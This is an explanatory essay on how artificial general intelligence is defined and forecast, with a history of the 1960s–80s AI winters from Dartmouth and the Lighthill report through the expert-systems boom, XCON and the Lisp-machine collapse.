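# When artificial general intelligence might arrive, and what past AI winters say about it

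## What AGI, a timeline and an AI winter are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Researchers have been predicting it since 1956, when the field got its name. Twice, in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, the predictions failed and funders withdrew much of their money. People in the field call such a period an AI winter. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Most researchers and forecasters surveyed now think AGI is more likely than not to arrive this century, but their dates range from the next few years to after 2100, and they disagree on whether larger versions of existing methods will be enough to achieve it.

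Some of that spread comes from people using "AGI" to mean different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked, treats AGI as a family of related concepts. It also finds that people who share a definition and look at the same data still disagree a good deal, so careful definitions will not settle the dispute. But a forecast date means very little without the threshold for AGI it assumes, and those thresholds differ more than the shared name suggests.

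### Six bars for one word

Surveys have used high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for longer than any other threshold. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys authors at the main machine-learning conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks in which being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether people would adopt them. AI Impacts asked other respondents about full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

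HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same by definition. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet the survey's combined date for FAOL was 69 years later than its date for HLMI. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the question's wording does not support this, because it concerns machines that people *could* build. Perhaps respondents picture a whole job, including its miscellaneous duties, when they read "occupation", and a list of separate chores when they read "task". A later analysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that people have reported the HLMI figure far more widely than the FAOL one, so the choice of question affects what the public hears.

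The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a standing group of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters (people with a top record in scored forecasting tournaments). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by the panel's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, sets two conditions for a commercially available system. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform the 90th-percentile human professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Panelists forecast the year in which more than half of them will agree that such a system exists, not when one will first exist. A footnote to the same post instead requires a system to beat top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, with no price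 limit and no occupation-by-occupation test.

Forecasting websites need criteria that somebody can check, and this pushes them towards lists of tests. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* asked for a single system that could do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a hidden person and a hidden machine and try to tell them apart, at the level of a prize for chatbots called the Loebner Silver Prize;
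- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that common sense resolves;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-admissions test, from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

According to the question's text, the bar is "arguably somewhat lower" than some others, and the site later changed the title to *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

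A harder Metaculus question asks when the "first general AI system" will be devised. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that question on the prediction market Manifold, lists the criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio, with judges instructed to unmask the machine. It must answer at least 90% of a broad set of exam-style questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It must also be able to control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

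The automated coder, a narrower target than AGI, has become important in recent forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as a system that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. The paper forecasts when such a system will arrive and mostly drops the term AGI, since people define it in so many ways. The test for an automated coder is a thought experiment in which such a company today loses all its human programmers and lets the system use 5% of its computing supply. The system qualifies if the work goes as fast as it would with the human programmers and no AI. The forecasters focus on coding because they expect that automating it would speed up AI research.

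The table lists the six bars in rough order of difficulty. The tasks in its last column are illustrations, except for the game and the model car, which come from the criteria.

| Bar | Physical work | Limit on cost | A task that it requires and the row above does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakly general system | None | None | (Lowest row) Exploring all of *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| Automated coder | None | 5% of the company's computing supply | Keeping a laboratory's whole codebase working without a human programmer |
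| First general system | One assembly job | None | Building the model car |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's AGI | None | Five times human labour | Drafting merger contracts better than nine lawyers in ten |
| HLMI | All | Cheaper than people | Rewiring an old house |
| FAOL | All | Cheaper than people | None |

A system that meets a harder definition may still fail an easier one. A system could meet the expert panel's definition and be unable to hold a screwdriver, and an automated coder might be very bad at Atari games.

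Even within one narrow field, the forecast date can depend heavily on the threshold chosen. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence separates three degrees of automation by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it stopped work. At "adequacy", the machines could just about keep the sector running alone. At "parity", removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as is already true in chess, where a human partner adds nothing to the computer's play. The post says that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who thinks powerful AI is only a few years away.

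The predicted date can also refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when ordinary products use it and when it measurably affects the economy or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the lag for AI could be much shorter. Some forecasters predict the effects rather than the capability, and use the term *transformative AI* for systems that change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

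### How to read a timeline

In its fullest form, a timeline is a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. Its median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. A forecaster with a median of 2040 thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive after 2040 as before it. The same forecaster may well give a 10% chance to arrival before 2030 and another 10% to arrival after 2100, a spread that the median alone doesn't show.

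Few people have a probability in mind for every future year, so surveyors ask for a few points on the curve. AI Impacts gave half of its respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the matching years. The other half got three intervals (10, 20 and 40 years) and supplied the probabilities. The analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The "50% by" date that newspapers print is where the average curve reaches 50%, which may not be a date any respondent gave.

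Some forecasters doubt that AGI will arrive at all, or at least within the period in question, so they can't easily name a year. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked its panel for the probability that AGI will arrive before 2100, and then for the year of arrival, assuming it does arrive before then. The median answer to the second question is a conditional median.

Take an invented forecaster and lend her the two headline figures of that panel's median expert: an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, and a conditional median of 2050. The 2050 figure does not mean that she thinks AGI as likely as not by 2050. It means that half of her 80% falls by 2050:

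P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, given before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

So her unconditional chance by 2050 is 40%. She reaches even odds in the year when the conditional probability is 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or 62.5%. If she also gives a conditional 75% by 2065, and the curve is roughly straight between 2050 and 2065, that year is about 2057. The gap between her conditional median and the year she reaches even odds widens as the chance of arrival falls. A forecaster who gives AGI only a 45% chance before 2100 never reaches even odds this century, but her conditional median could still be 2050.

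This multiplication is only approximate for a real panel, because the person who gives the middle answer to one question may not give the middle answer to the other.

### The machine-learning terms

Most present AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit weights the numbers it receives, combines them and passes on a result. The adjustable weights are the network's parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the network's errors on examples. Engineers choose the design and the examples, but they do not write the rules the finished network follows.

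Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single operation, and people in the field often call computing resources "compute". Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text or other data, such as the next word in a document. Reinforcement learning commonly follows. The model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. Inference compute is the computation used when a trained model works on a problem. A developer can increase it without changing the model's parameters by letting the model produce a longer chain of reasoning or make many attempts.

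A time horizon measures what an AI model can do by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 METR gave a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This means the model succeeded about four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person roughly three hours. It does not mean that the model worked for three hours, or that it could do any three hours of a person's job.

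### Where "AI winter" comes from

An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for AI research and interest in it drop sharply after results fall short of expectations. Sarma and colleagues instead describe winters as times when research advances slow down. Either can happen without the other.

The term "AI winter" goes back at least to a 1984 panel discussion at the meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas. Companies were then rushing into expert systems, programs that apply hand-written if-then rules from human specialists to a narrow field. In the printed transcript, McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues' *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985), Drew McDermott of Yale opens by describing a worst case set five years ahead. In this scenario, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme collapses because its autonomous vehicles do not drive, and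 Japan's government abandons its Fifth Generation computer project. Every start-up fails, the large companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI. He says this is "called the 'AI Winter' by some", so the phrase was already in use. He did not think this scenario, or even a milder version of it, was likely.

The transcript does not contain the warning that popular histories attribute to Roger Schank of Yale and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, of a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, funders then cut their budgets, and serious research ends. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He feared that the AI groups big companies had set up, staffed by people who had barely studied the subject, would produce less than their employers expected, and that the companies'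 presidents would then complain to the top of the Defense Department. McDermott doubted the premise. He went through four mistaken expectations that customers might hold (about what the systems can do, how much training their builders need, how often projects succeed and how often the finished programs err) and argued that customers who discovered their mistakes would become better informed and keep paying.

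Other speakers were calmer still. Ron Ohlander, who funded AI research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, expected a shake-out among companies but thought government funding would hold steady or grow. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted at most an "AI dusk", with a smaller, less fragile bubble. But a member of the audience asked for examples of expert systems in successful everyday use, and said he could think of only one, which was fast becoming "ancient history".

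### Whether, when and how

The Austin panel argued about money and expectations, and hardly at all about whether intelligent machines are possible. Whether AGI is possible, when it will arrive and what method will produce it are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks his group's model is appropriate only for people who have already considered whether AGI is possible and found it a serious prospect, because the model estimates dates and assumes that AGI is possible.

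Evidence on one question is often weak evidence on another. If a method fails, AGI will probably arrive later, but another method may still work. A funding cut can delay a method that would have succeeded. And someone can be sure that AGI is possible, because human brains are physical things with general intelligence, without having any idea which decade it will arrive in.

Schank, for example, was pessimistic on some of these questions but not others. He told the panel he did not much believe in expert systems. Ten years earlier he had thought he could solve his chosen problems within a decade, but he now said fifty years might not be enough. He still urged the young people in the room to choose the science of AI over the start-ups.

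## The first boom and the cuts of 1966–1974

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two young mathematicians, wrote it with Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund ten men to work together for two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped for "a significant advance" on at least one problem, such as language, abstraction or self-improvement. They wrote that computers might be too slow or have too little memory, but that the larger obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

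Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology arrived partway through that summer with a working program, the Logic Theorist. KubeDojo's *The Summer AI Named Itself*, an online history, counts it as the only substantial demonstration at the workshop. The program searched for proofs in symbolic logic using rules of thumb, or heuristics, instead of trying every possible proof. One heuristic was to work backwards from the theorem by finding a statement that implied it in one step, making that statement the new goal, and repeating until the goal was something already proved. Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, applied the same approach to other kinds of puzzle. According to This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell*, the two programs did well enough to confirm an old belief that reasoning was the glory of human intelligence,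 and anyone who held that belief could easily conclude that the hardest part was done.

### The predictions

Simon drew roughly that conclusion in public on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. In the printed address, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. They also expected that in a "visible future", which they did not date, machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does.

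The chess prediction is the easiest to judge. It was due by 1967, and Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) dates its fulfilment to 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov on vastly more powerful hardware. Whether the other three came true depends on what counts as "important" or "considerable". Simon never retracted any of them. When a philosopher asked him for the reference, he replied, in Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), that the four were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons. That is hard to accept unless one treats the ten-year deadline as unimportant.

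Simon's broader predictions came closer to what people now mean by AGI. In 1960 he expected machines to be able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years, as quoted by the historian Thomas Haigh in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). Most histories repeat the version in Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, or by 1985. This is close to the definition of HLMI without the condition on price. Minsky allowed more time, expecting in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, according to the online essay *The Lighthill Report 1973*.

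In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The quotation is therefore poor evidence of what he believed, though popular accounts such as Brewminate's *The Perceptron* still attribute it to him without mentioning the denial. Even the genuine quotations are a skewed sample, because people remember bold forecasts by famous men. Later researchers therefore compiled databases of old predictions to study them statistically.

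### Why the programs did not grow

After the first burst of programs, Newell concentrated on the limitations and inflexibilities that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind, as National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) recounts. The most stubborn limitation was a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a program has ten choices at each step and the solution lies five steps away. There are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible sequences, and a machine that checks a million a second gets through them in a tenth of a second. Now put the solution twenty steps away:

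10²⁰ sequences ÷ 10⁶ per second = 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 3 million years

This is the combinatorial explosion. A computer a thousand times faster would still need about 3,000 years. Given the full 3 million years, it could search only three steps deeper than the slower machine. Better heuristics, or rules of thumb, help far more. If one reliably cuts the ten choices at each step to three, the slower machine has 3²⁰ sequences to search, about 3.5 billion, and finishes in an hour. With two choices, it needs about a second.

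Because of this arithmetic, a demonstration on a small problem revealed little about a large one. Heuristics can reduce the search, but somebody has to supply them, and a good rule for chess is useless for chemistry. The founders had anticipated the explosion. McCarthy and colleagues wrote in 1955 that trying all possible answers was inefficient and that the field needed a theory of how large a calculation would be. But they seem to have underestimated how much knowledge of each subject the heuristics would require. The outlook worsened when AI researchers applied complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much work a problem requires, and found that many of their central problems were NP-complete or harder. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of such a problem without the work exploding as the problem grows.

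### What *Perceptrons* proved

Other researchers tried to build machines that learned their rules from examples. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in a university laboratory with money from the US Navy. Each of its units processed part of an image, and the machine added up their weighted signals and fired if the total passed a threshold. Training adjusted that single layer of weights. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such a machine cannot perform some tasks, whatever its weights are.

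The smallest case is "exclusive or", or XOR, where the machine must fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂, the weights w₁ and w₂, and the threshold t. The machine fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than t, which gives four requirements:

- With both inputs off it must stay silent, so t is at least 0.
- With only the first input on it must fire, so w₁ > t.
- With only the second input on it must fire, so w₂ > t.
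- With both on it must stay silent, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the second and third requirements gives w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t, which violates the fourth requirement. No weights meet all four requirements, so no training procedure can find them. Minsky and Papert proved that, for a picture of any size, a perceptron can tell whether the number of black dots is odd only if at least one of its units takes input from the entire picture. XOR is the same problem for a picture with only two points.

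None of this applies to a network with another layer. If a middle unit h fires only when both inputs are on, and the output unit fires when x₁ + x₂ − 2h is greater than 0.5, the network computes XOR. Researchers knew in 1969 that the proof did not cover deeper networks, but they had no good method for training the middle units. Minsky and Papert suspected that the extra layers would not help much, but they did not prove it.

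Funding for neural networks was scarce through the 1970s and into the early 1980s. It is unclear how much the book contributed to this, because the leading laboratories had already turned to programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

### Machine translation, 1966

Machine translation was the first field to lose its sponsors. US agencies had funded it for about a decade, largely to read Russian science. A 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM, using a few dozen selected sentences and a 250-word vocabulary, had made success look near. In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, acting also for the Pentagon and the CIA, asked for expert advice. John R. Pierce of Bell Labs chaired the resulting Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee. Its report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), became known by the committee's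 initials, ALPAC.

The committee looked at quality, cost and need. Its evidence on quality included a reading test with Russian scientific papers. Readers of raw machine output in physics were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When a human editor had corrected the output, comprehension was still 13% lower. The Air Force's machine service, including editors, cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, against $33 for human contractors. There was also no shortage of translators. One government translation service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

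The committee also printed recent output from four systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration. The older sentences were easier to read because the demonstration's makers had chosen simple text. The committee called early results of this kind "deceptively encouraging" and saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would come some day, but that nobody knew how soon the necessary knowledge would arrive.

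Various agencies had already spent $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related work. The National Research Council was an adviser, though popular accounts say it spent the money itself and then ended its support. The committee wanted the government to keep funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science. Pierce estimated that this would cost $2.5 million to $3 million a year, more than the agencies' past average of $2 million. Hutchins (1996), which reexamined the report's wording thirty years later, found that people often forget or misunderstand what the committee wrote.

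The sponsoring agencies had begun to withdraw before the report. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that they had grown steadily more pessimistic over the previous four or five years and had already cut their funding. American funding for the subject then largely ended. The Air Force, whose service had fared so badly, kept its translating machine until 1970 and then replaced it with a newer one.

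### Congress and the Pentagon's money

The next setback was political and had little to do with what AI programs could do. In the 1960s DARPA, then called ARPA, paid for most of the field, without asking for specific results or holding a formal competition. It reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world together, and most of that went to MIT and Stanford. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress came to think that the military had too much influence over university research. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required the Pentagon's research to have a direct military purpose, though Haigh dates this restriction on ARPA to legislation of 1973, around the time that the agency added "Defense" to its name. University laboratories then had to justify their work by its military use, and by 1974 money for open-ended projects was scarce.

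The amount of money AI lost through this is uncertain. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later recalled talk at DARPA of teaching some people a lesson by cutting their two-million-dollar-a-year contracts to almost nothing. He blamed his colleagues, who had promised too much in one proposal and felt unable to promise less in the next. His account describes the mood at the time and doesn't establish how much was cut. It does suggest that disappointment with AI and the new law both played a part, so their separate effects are hard to determine.

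### The Lighthill report and its critics

In Britain the decision lay with the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI. The council published his survey with replies in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). McCarthy writes in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the survey was meant to help the council decide on requests for support. Haigh writes that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. Both can be true, since Edinburgh was asking the council for an expensive American computer.

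Lighthill spent two months on the survey. He divided the field into advanced automation (A), computer models of the brain and nervous system (C), and a bridge between them (B), which he identified with building robots. He thought A and C had made respectable progress, though less than people had promised. He saw little value in B, and without B he did not think AI was a single subject.

His main technical charge was that researchers had failed to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied. Programs worked only when programmers built in a lot of human knowledge about a narrow problem. In chess, his test case, the best programs after about 25 years of work played like experienced members of an English county club, and masters beat them easily. Even that strength came from a formula for judging positions that people had written from their own experience, while the computer contributed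 speed. A general-purpose problem solver seemed to him "as remote as ever". Some scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge might arrive in the 1980s, and he advised readers to compare such predictions with how earlier ones had turned out.

Stuart Sutherland replied in the same volume. He was a psychologist at the University of Sussex, which had one of Britain's two main AI groups. He argued that B should stand for basic research, with its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. He said this research had produced most of the field's new ideas and programming languages, which were then used in A and C. He defended robots as a check on self-deception, because a machine that takes its input directly from the world exposes problems that people otherwise solve for it without noticing, such as making sense of messy real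 images. He added that failed forecasts have no bearing on the merit of what researchers have achieved.

Sutherland accepted the mathematics of the combinatorial explosion but disputed what Lighthill inferred from it. Researchers had known about the problem for years and used heuristics to deal with it. He called Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could ever cope with a large body of knowledge "almost an act of faith", because nobody could yet know. But he admitted that no one was close to making a program create its own heuristics, and Lighthill's case was strongest on this point. Roger Needham, Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Michie also contributed comments.

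Lighthill's forecasts have a mixed record. He reported that people who had studied the work generally thought highly general systems, able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge, would not arrive in the twentieth century, and they did not. He also thought that recognising handwritten characters was "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s machines were reading handwritten cheques.

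The published version omits Lighthill's comments on particular British projects and contains no costed recommendations, so it gives no figure for the funding the field lost. An introduction to a later online edition describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Work continued at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex, however, and the government returned to the subject on a large scale in the early 1980s, so accounts that say the report ended British AI research go too far.

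### Speech understanding

DARPA's dispute with its speech researchers is the case that seems to connect a specific promise to a specific contract. In 1971 the agency began a five-year programme to build systems that could recognise spoken sentences from a limited vocabulary in close to real time. DARPA expected a system that a pilot could talk to. Carnegie Mellon University's system understood English only when the words came in particular orders. According to the usual account, DARPA felt cheated and in 1974 cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year.

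The programme ran until 1976, so the 1974 decision either ended one contract within it or is misdated. Three teams demonstrated their systems in 1976, and Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the original goals. Much of its success came from storing in advance what a speaker might say, which bore out Lighthill's complaint. But commercial speech recognition later used statistical techniques from the same group, so the research was useful even though it disappointed its sponsor.

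### Whether the 1970s were a winter

Haigh argues that the first AI winter, usually dated 1974 to 1980 and said to include these episodes, never happened. He looked at membership of SIGART, the artificial-intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. Membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by the middle of 1978. It grew by about 23% a year in what were supposedly the worst years, compared with about 19% a year before them. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s, after a pause in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age.

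He attributes the legend to the few laboratories hurt by the cuts. Only they had received large, informal ARPA contracts, and their people gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. He also doubts that Lighthill's attack on one British group set off an international collapse. In a sequel, also in Communications of the ACM, he places the real winter after the boom of the 1980s.

Membership figures are good evidence of interest in AI. SIGART nearly tripled in size in five years, so if a winter requires interest to fall sharply, the American 1970s do not qualify. The figures are much weaker evidence of funding. Joining a society costs little, and SIGART's members included people in other fields who thought that AI might be relevant to them. ARPA had supplied so much of the field's money that a cut at two or three laboratories could have reduced the total even while membership grew. Unlike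 in 2026, AI had few products whose sales might have made up the difference. Even without a cut, if total funding had stayed level while the number of researchers grew as fast as SIGART, the money per researcher would have fallen by almost two-thirds.

Membership in an American society is weak evidence about Britain. The loss of official confidence there after 1973 best fits the term "winter", though it describes only one country. For the United States, yearly figures for DARPA and National Science Foundation spending on AI would come closest to settling whether there was a winter. The usual accounts rely instead on single contracts and researchers' memories.

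## The expert-systems boom, its collapse and the recovery

Historians agree much more about the winter of the late 1980s. Even Haigh, who denies that there was a winter in the 1970s, accepts this one. His *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a bubble that grew quickly in the early 1980s, burst at the end of the decade and left AI in a slump for about twenty years. The main product behind the bubble was the expert system, a program that used hand-written if-then rules.

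Expert systems were partly a response to the combinatorial explosion. During the 1970s many researchers stopped looking for a more powerful general method of reasoning and instead gave their programs more knowledge of particular subjects. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a former student of Simon's, led this work. His group built Dendral, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, and Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a highly skilled professional.

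### How the rules run

An expert system has a set of rules, a working memory that holds the facts of the current case, and an interpreter that compares the two. Take an invented program that checks orders for computers, with three rules:

1. IF the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, THEN add a controller.
2. IF a controller has no slot yet and some cabinet has a free slot, THEN put the controller there.
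3. IF a controller has no slot yet and no cabinet has a free slot, THEN add a cabinet with four free slots.

A customer orders a processor, a disk drive and a cabinet that the processor fills. At first only rule 1 applies, so the program adds a controller. The controller has no free slot, so rule 3 applies and the program adds a second cabinet. That creates free slots, so rule 2 applies and the program puts the controller in one of them. No rule applies any longer, so the program stops.

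The facts determined the order in which the program ran its rules, which is why rule 3 ran before rule 2. A programmer could therefore add a rule without working out where in a sequence it belonged. The program could also explain its answer by listing the rules it had used. Mycin ran its rules in the other direction. It began with a possible diagnosis, found the rules that would establish it, and asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed.

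Now suppose the customer picks a new drive that needs more power than the cabinet supplies. No rule covers power, so the program approves a computer that will not start and gives no warning. Engineers call such a program brittle. Adding a rule about power would fix this fault but not those caused by other missing rules. Specialists called knowledge engineers therefore spent much of their time interviewing experts, running test cases and tracing each mistake to a missing or faulty rule.

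### XCON

Many companies decided to invest in expert systems because of XCON, originally called R1. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built it for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC supported about 400 components for its VAX-11/780 computer and let customers combine them freely, so nearly every machine was unique. Technical editors had to check each order for missing or incompatible parts, and DEC's own attempts to automate the job had failed.

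McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) recounts how the program grew. The version he demonstrated in April 1979 had about 250 rules, could configure simple orders and had taken about three months of one person's work. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, because the special cases took twice as many as the basic task. (Haigh gives 480 for the first release, perhaps counting only the rules about configuration itself.) One rule, for fitting a terminal interface, had eight conditions, and its only action was to start a check for panel space.

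DEC then ran the program on 50 recent orders, and six experts who examined the results found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than the human editors normally worked out. DEC began to use the program regularly in January 1980. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each, so a blind search could have involved trying up to 3¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences. XCON needed very little search because its rules contained enough knowledge to choose the next part correctly at each step.

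McDermott admitted he had been lucky in his choice of problem. He had nearly started with DEC's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and less specific constraints. He thought that if he had, DEC would probably never have adopted the program. XCON's success was therefore weaker evidence about other fields than many buyers thought.

Estimates of XCON's savings vary widely. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC about $25 million a year. According to Haigh, DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Some popular accounts give $40 million as the total over six years, or less than $7 million a year.

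### The money that followed

According to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), companies invested roughly $1 billion in AI in 1985 alone. Most of it went to in-house departments at firms such as IBM and General Motors. Start-ups sold consulting and "shells", which were expert systems without rules, so that customers could add their own. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies and McDermott founded one.

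Most AI researchers wrote their programs in a language called Lisp. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Incorporated, two companies that came out of MIT, sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp efficiently. Texas Instruments and Xerox sold competing machines.

Governments joined in, largely out of fear of Japan. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed, among other things, to build computers that people could use in ordinary language, and accounts of its budget range from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions. Feigenbaum campaigned for a comparable American effort and warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain set up the Alvey programme, with £350 million for computing research, which brought public money back to AI ten years after the Lighthill report. European governments launched a joint programme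 called ESPRIT.

DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. In their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put its total cost at $1 billion over ten years and describe its goal as a machine that could "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". By 1985 DARPA had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions. The plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. Many of today's shorter timelines rest on a similar assumption about neural networks.

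The project closest to AGI was Cyc, which Doug Lenat ran at an American industrial consortium. Lenat wanted to write down the everyday knowledge that narrow expert systems lacked. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system would know enough to learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but it never became able to teach itself this way. Haigh attributes this partly to the fact that a single consistent body of knowledge is impossible to build.

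### The collapse

The Lisp-machine market collapsed first, in 1987. Companies such as Sun Microsystems sold general-purpose workstations to many kinds of customer, so they could spread the cost of each new design over far more machines than a Lisp-machine maker such as Symbolics could. Other firms sold versions of Lisp for those workstations, and soon customers could run the same AI programs just as fast for less money. By a common estimate, an industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared within a year. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Incorporated later failed, and Texas Instruments and Xerox left the business. Investors in Lisp machines lost their money, but the AI programs still worked and users could run them on cheaper computers.

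The rule bases had a more serious problem, which was the cost of keeping them correct. XCON had about 6,200 rules after seven years, and Wright (1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40–50% of its product knowledge changed each year. At 50%, DEC had to revise about 3,100 rules a year, or twelve every working day. A simple model shows what this does to growth. Let N be the number of rules, f the fraction that goes out of date each year, and W the number of rules the staff can write or repair in a year. The rule base can grow only while W is greater than fN, so its ceiling is

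N = W ÷ f

If half the rules change each year (f = 0.5), a team that can update 3,100 rules a year can keep at most 6,200 current. To maintain twice as many, the company has to double the team permanently.

By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, so XCON probably still paid for itself if the $25 million estimate is roughly right. Few other companies had such a valuable problem to automate. Haigh adds that a shortage of AI specialists had driven up their wages, and that firms that bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it.

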